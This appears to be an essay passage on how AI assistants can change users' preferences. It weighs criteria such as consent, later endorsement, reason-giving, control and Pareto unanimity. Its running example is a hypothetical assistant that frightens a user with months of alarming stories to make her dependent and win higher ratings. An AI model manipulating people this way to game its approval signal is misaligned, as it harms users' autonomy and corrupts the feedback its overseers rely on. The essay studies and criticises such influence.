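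One could object that the description is incomplete and should record whatever makes the two cases different. Carroll and colleagues partly accept this but doubt that designers could elicit everything relevant, especially as numerical scores. Their argument also assumes opposite verdicts on the two cases, which someone could reject by saying that Diana has a right to her sofa. Their own assessment is cautious, marking leaving her alone as roughly acceptable and nudging her as hard to judge. Even so, the example makes a strong case that ratings are not enough, because the conspiracy theories and the exercise differ in what happened to the person between the two ratings.

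A misrating is easier to find than manipulation because the prediction and the rating differ, as when the model predicts 10 and Joan gives a 2. Suppose the assistant sends Joan a short lesson on investing every morning without asking her. In January she would have rated this 1, even after an accurate description, because figures bored her. By December she reads company accounts for pleasure and rates the lessons 9, as the model predicted. She would also have rated the reshaping plan, with its months of alarming stories, 1 in January, and in December she rates it 9, again as predicted. We therefore cannot distinguish the lessons from the stories by comparing predictions with ratings.

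### One version of the person as judge

Designers could choose one version of the person and judge everything by that version's standards, which Carroll and colleagues call the privileged objective. The standards could also come from someone the person has never been. In 1952 the philosopher Roderick Firth described an ideal observer who knows and perceives everything, and in 2004 Yudkowsky proposed following what people would want if they knew more and thought faster.

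Nobody can put Joan in such a state and ask her, so an approval model of the ideal Joan would have no ratings to learn from. Its errors would be harder to detect than those of a model of the actual Joan. Choosing a more ordinary judge, such as energetic Diana, means taking a side in the dispute without giving a reason. A well-chosen judge can also want something that changes the person for the worse, as Derek did when he longed to be a poet.

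A criterion for legitimate change would at least give a reason for trusting one version of a person over another. Philosophers and AI researchers have suggested several, which can be tested against the lessons, the alarming stories and two further cases. In the first, Joan's grandson, who gambles, asks his own assistant on Monday to block betting sites for a year and to ignore him if he changes his mind. On Friday night he begs it to lift the block, and a year later he is grateful that it didn't. In the second, Joan's assistant is so reliable that, without anyone planning it or Joan noticing, she gradually stops checking her statements and then stops having opinions about money at all.

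| Change | Earlier person consents | Later person endorses it, knowing how it happened | Works through reasons | Every reachable version prefers it to inaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrequested lessons | No | Yes | Mostly | No |
| Months of alarming stories | No | Possibly | No | No |
| Block on gambling | Monday yes, Friday no | Yes | Only when he asks for it | No |
| Slow drift | To each step, perhaps | Unknown | At each step, perhaps | Depends on how January's Joan rates the whole year |

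### The earlier person's consent

Under the simplest rule, later approval counts only if the person agreed to the change beforehand, after hearing an accurate account of it. This rule resembles what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the present-aim theory, under which people should act on their current aims and give no special weight to their later ones. Carroll and colleagues match that theory to scoring plans by a person's initial state. They also report Parfit's doubt that anyone can evaluate a life from outside time, because every evaluation is made at a particular moment.

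This rule correctly discredits approval produced by the alarming stories. But it also discredits approval produced by the lessons and by most schooling, because no six-year-old agrees to become someone who values algebra. A defender can reply that children are a special case and that an assistant should not lecture an adult who doesn't want it to, even if the results are good. That seems fair, since the assistant could have asked first.

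Asking Joan may not help if she cannot judge the answer. In 2014 the philosopher L. A. Paul argued, as Carroll and colleagues summarise her, that people have no rational basis for decisions that change who they are. Edna Ullmann-Margalit had similarly argued in 2006 that a big decision changes the standards by which the person would assess it. Someone can tell January's Joan that most people who finish the lessons enjoy them, but she still cannot feel the appeal of that enjoyment. Her refusal is therefore less informative than her refusal of a loan whose terms she understands.

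Carroll and colleagues group Agnes Callard with Paul, but Callard's work on aspiration suggests a solution. People often begin with what she calls a proleptic reason, a partial and indirect grasp of a value they expect to understand better later. Joan may find figures dull and still suspect that she is missing something. She can agree to a week of lessons on that basis and decide again on Sunday, without claiming to know what December will be like.

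But deciding again every week makes slow drift harder to stop. Suppose that in January Joan would give a 2 to an assistant that runs everything without her ever looking, and that her rating rises by half a point each month. If she accepts any step that changes her rating by less than a point, she accepts all twelve and ends the year at 8. She would have refused the same 6-point change all at once. Asking her about the whole path in January would avoid this, if someone could predict the path.

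The grandson did consent on Monday, but he withdrew his consent on Friday. Economists have studied such people for decades, including Thomas Schelling, who wrote about those who turn to an outside enforcer because they cannot keep to their own plans. Carroll and colleagues point out that the right course of action is usually clear in this literature, which removes most of the difficulty. Few people would side with the gambler at midnight. Alice's case is less clear because she may have given in to a craving, or she may have thought about it and decided that she would rather enjoy her dinners.

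Consent also loses its force if someone manipulated the person into giving it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) reports that medical ethicists widely accept this but agree far less on how to tell which influences are manipulative. Applying a consent rule to a persuasive assistant therefore requires a separate account of manipulation.

### The later person's endorsement

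In 2019 L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge, a subtle influence that does not force anyone's choice, is legitimate if it leaves the person better off by their own later judgement. Applied to Joan's assistant, this rule makes later approval the target again, and the alarming stories pass with a 9. Richard Pettigrew raised the same problem in 2022, arguing that the rule misleads if the nudge manipulated the person into having different preferences. He proposed instead that the person must judge the nudge beneficial both before and after it. Under his test, Joan's judgement in January could again rule out the lessons as well as the stories.

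John Christman's theory of autonomy uses a person's later judgement together with information about their past. According to Quante's *Autonomous by default* (2012), the theory starts from the accounts of Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin, in which autonomy depends on whether people want to have the desires they have. Christman also considers how they acquired those desires. According to Mele's *History and Personal Autonomy* (2020), Christman's first condition is that the person did not resist the desire's development while paying attention to it, or would not have resisted if they had paid attention.

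The lessons meet this condition, because Joan could see her own interest growing and kept reading. The gambler fought the block on Friday, but the condition concerns his new wish to stay away from betting, which he may never have fought. The alarming stories fail the condition if Joan would have cancelled them in March had she realised what they were for.

For slow drift, the second half of the condition is the useful part, because Joan never paid attention to the change. Developers could estimate what she would have done if she had. They could send a random half of the assistant's users a short monthly summary of how their habits have changed, such as how often they still open their statements. If many of those users start checking their statements again, the silence of the other half is poor evidence that they endorse the change. This would measure people's reactions directly, though only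 to changes the developers thought to list.

But the answer depends on when the person pays attention, because thorough manipulation changes how they judge the manipulation itself. In March, Joan would have cancelled the stories. By December, she can read the complete record, including the assistant's reasons for choosing each story, and say she is glad somebody finally opened her eyes.

One reply is to count an endorsement only if the person can still think critically about it. Christman, in *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, describes a view of political legitimacy that similarly requires citizens to be able to reflect rationally on their values and appraise them. In December, Joan dismisses anything her bank tells her without considering it, so her 9 would not count. This deals with crude cases, but a subtler plan might leave her able to reason well about everything except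 the assistant, and a general test of her reasoning would miss the damage.

Christman later asked whether a person who reflects on a desire's history would feel alienated from it, and Quante devotes his paper to assessing that condition. The condition may miss some manipulation, because people come to like what they have when they can get nothing else, a pattern Jon Elster examined in *Sour Grapes*. Someone whose assistant has quietly closed off every alternative may look back on the process with contentment and feel no alienation.

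### A process that works through reasons

Developers could judge a change in a person by examining what the system did to cause it. *Manipulation* (Todd, 2013) distinguishes manipulation from both coercion and rational persuasion. This suggests the rule that a change is legitimate if the system gave the person reasons and the person changed because of them. The rule is practical because developers can apply it to a record of the assistant's messages without deciding which version of Joan to trust.

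Approval won through the alarming stories is easy to discredit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists ten tactics that people ordinarily call manipulation, and the reshaping plan uses at least two of them. It heightens a fear to change the person's mind, and it makes them doubt their own judgement so that they rely on the manipulator's.

The list is hard to turn into a definition. One proposal is that manipulation bypasses reason, as people imagine subliminal advertising does. None of the ten tactics would then count, because someone who is pressured or afraid is still deliberating. Another proposal, from Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, is that manipulation is hidden influence. This covers deception and many uses of psychological bias, but it leaves out nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure, which people call manipulation even though they are easy to notice. If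 we define manipulation as every influence other than coercion and rational persuasion, and forbid it absolutely, rational persuasion is the only permissible influence left. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a radical conclusion that few would accept.

Having to present information in some way does not make every way of presenting it acceptable. Patients seem more likely to choose an operation when they hear that 90 per cent survive it than when they hear that 10 per cent die, and the surgeon has to say one or the other first. Some defenders of nudging infer that choosing the more helpful wording cannot be manipulative, since some wording is unavoidable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds with the example of a man on a packed underground train, who is bound to bump into people but is not entitled to bump a rival for a job out of the door. Similarly, Joan's assistant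 has to put some item at the top of her morning report, but it would be wrong to put the most frightening one there so that she depends on the assistant more.

The gambling block raises a different problem for the rule, because it keeps temptation away from the grandson without giving him a reason for anything. A drug that reduced his cravings would also give him no reasons, since it would act on his brain chemistry. People accept such treatment because the patient had reasons for choosing it, so the rule should apply to that choice and not to every later step, which makes the rule depend on consent again. The lessons also rely partly on habit and praise, as most teaching does.

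Slow drift may satisfy the rule completely. Every report the assistant sends is true, and it is reasonable to trust a source that has always been right. Joan has a good reason each time she leaves a statement unopened, but by the end of the year she could no longer tell if the assistant started making mistakes.

### Keeping the power to change course

Nora Ammann, who works on AI alignment, focuses on control instead. In *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, she argues that AI systems must neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. An assistant that kept Joan exactly as she was in January would cause no illegitimate changes, but it would prevent legitimate ones. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* bases the same demand on the claim that values are malleable and that AI systems are increasingly able to affect how they change.

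Ammann holds that the legitimacy of a value change depends on how it came about, whatever the new values are. She compares three people who come to love jazz. The first suspects that jazz has something he can't yet hear and goes to concerts until he can. The second joins a cult that reveres jazz and uses psychological pressure and drugs on its members. Both end up loving jazz, so the difference in legitimacy must come from the process. Ammann tentatively proposes that it depends on how far people direct the change themselves and can slow, stop or redirect it. The third person watches what a recommender system serves. Nobody coerced them, but they did not seek out jazz either, and the system may have made it harder to stop. Ammann leaves this case undecided and describes her proposal as a starting point.

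By this standard, the lessons pass if Joan can end them just by asking. The alarming stories fail because they work by destroying her willingness to listen to anyone who might tell her to stop. Slow drift is a matter of degree, because she could start checking her statements again at any time but is less and less likely to think of it.

The gambling block is the awkward case because its whole purpose is to take away the power to change course. Alice's first request has the same purpose. Critics of the proposal have compared such changes to a narrow bridge that is dangerous to stop on halfway. Ammann grants that her standard excludes some good changes. For example, it would ordinarily forbid pressing a button that made everyone peaceful. She accepts this because she thinks abandoning legitimacy risks much worse outcomes. One could also let people give up control for a fixed period chosen while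 calm, which would allow the gambler's year-long block but still exclude anything permanent.

Control protects people only if their judgement works when they use it. Wei Dai, who raised the problem of dangerous ideas with Turner, has argued that people's values may be as unreliable in unfamiliar situations as a learned model is on inputs unlike its training data. People may judge sensibly only within a small range of familiar situations and badly outside it. If so, an AI system could corrupt someone's values without being designed to or having any incentive to, by introducing new options and arguments faster than the person can cope with them.

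A fair reply to Wei Dai's argument is that people can also reason explicitly, and that this has worked well in environments very unlike the ones humans evolved in. He agrees that intuition and explicit reasoning can check each other, but adds that both can go wrong in the same direction, as when someone argues themselves into what they already wanted to believe. If he is right, a person could pass every test of consent, reasons and control and still end up with values that a slower process would have exposed as a mistake. Researchers have no measure of how wide the range of familiar situations is, so it is hard to say how much his argument should matter for an assistant that manages a pension.

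### Agreement among every reachable version

Carroll and colleagues try to avoid judging influence. Their constrained objective combines real-time reward with a ban on changing how a person's reward functions develop. This rules out the influence in the alarming stories, but also any lesson or treatment that succeeds in changing what the person wants.

Their other proposal, ParetoUD, allows influence that nobody could object to. A policy π is unambiguously desirable (the "UD") if every reachable version of the person rates it at least as highly as inaction:

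$$EU_\theta(\pi) \geq EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every } \theta \in \Theta$$

Here π_noop is the policy of doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, ParetoUD selects a Pareto efficient one, meaning that no other passing policy is better for one version and at least as good for all the rest. The idea comes from game theory, where a deal should leave no participant worse off than staying out of it would. Carroll and colleagues see it as generalising Pettigrew's rule from a single nudge to a long series of actions.

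The paper's example is Taylor, who cannot decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The AI system can persuade Taylor to take up either career, or it can do nothing. Taylor the cook would have preferred cooking and Taylor the teacher would have preferred teaching, so the problem is normatively ambiguous. But all three versions of Taylor agree that staying undecided is worst, so ParetoUD allows the system to encourage either choice. ParetoUD never adds one version's points to another's, so it doesn't have to assume, as real-time reward does, that their points are worth the same.

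Taylor's selves agree, which is unusual. ParetoUD selects inaction in the next three cases because tired Diana objects to the nudge, the original Bob objects to the conspiracy theories, and Derek's future poet self objects to the poetry. Joan's lessons fail because her January self rates them below being left alone, and the gambling block fails because the grandson's Friday-night self does the same. Carroll and colleagues reply that if a system can do nothing unambiguously good, its designers should ask whether to build it. This is good advice in the case of the conspiracy theories, but it would also stop people from building most tutors and therapy programs.

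Versions of Joan who will never exist also have a veto, because Θ contains every state that some policy could bring about. It includes the terrified Joan of the reshaping plan, even if the assistant never sends her an alarming story. Suppose that this Joan distrusts her bank, so she rates the honest plan 2 because it pays off a loan there, and rates inaction 4. The honest plan is then forbidden. A more persuasive assistant can bring about more versions of Joan, each with a possible veto, so the rule may allow the assistant to do less as it becomes more capable.

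Unanimity does not guarantee a decent process either. In another of the paper's examples, which Carroll and colleagues concede is implausible, a man wants to drink two units of water a day but always drinks one less than he aims for, so he drinks one. An assistant can make him anxious enough about dehydration to aim for three, and he then drinks two. His original self gets the amount he wanted, and his anxious selves also prefer two units to one, so ParetoUD permits frightening him even though his own ratings at the time fall from −1 to −5.

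Pettigrew has also proposed a less demanding rule, which takes a weighted average of what a person's different selves want. No single version then has a veto, so the lessons and the gambling block could both go ahead. Carroll and colleagues consider this a significant step, but they ask where the weights would come from and warn that a person who reassesses them at every decision may end up with inconsistent plans. For Joan, the result depends almost entirely on the weight given to the terrified version. If the Joan of January and the Joan of December each get a weight of one half, the reshaping plan averages 5 and the honest plan, rated 7 and 2, averages 4.5. To prevent that result, someone has to give December's Joan less weight because of what the assistant did to her.
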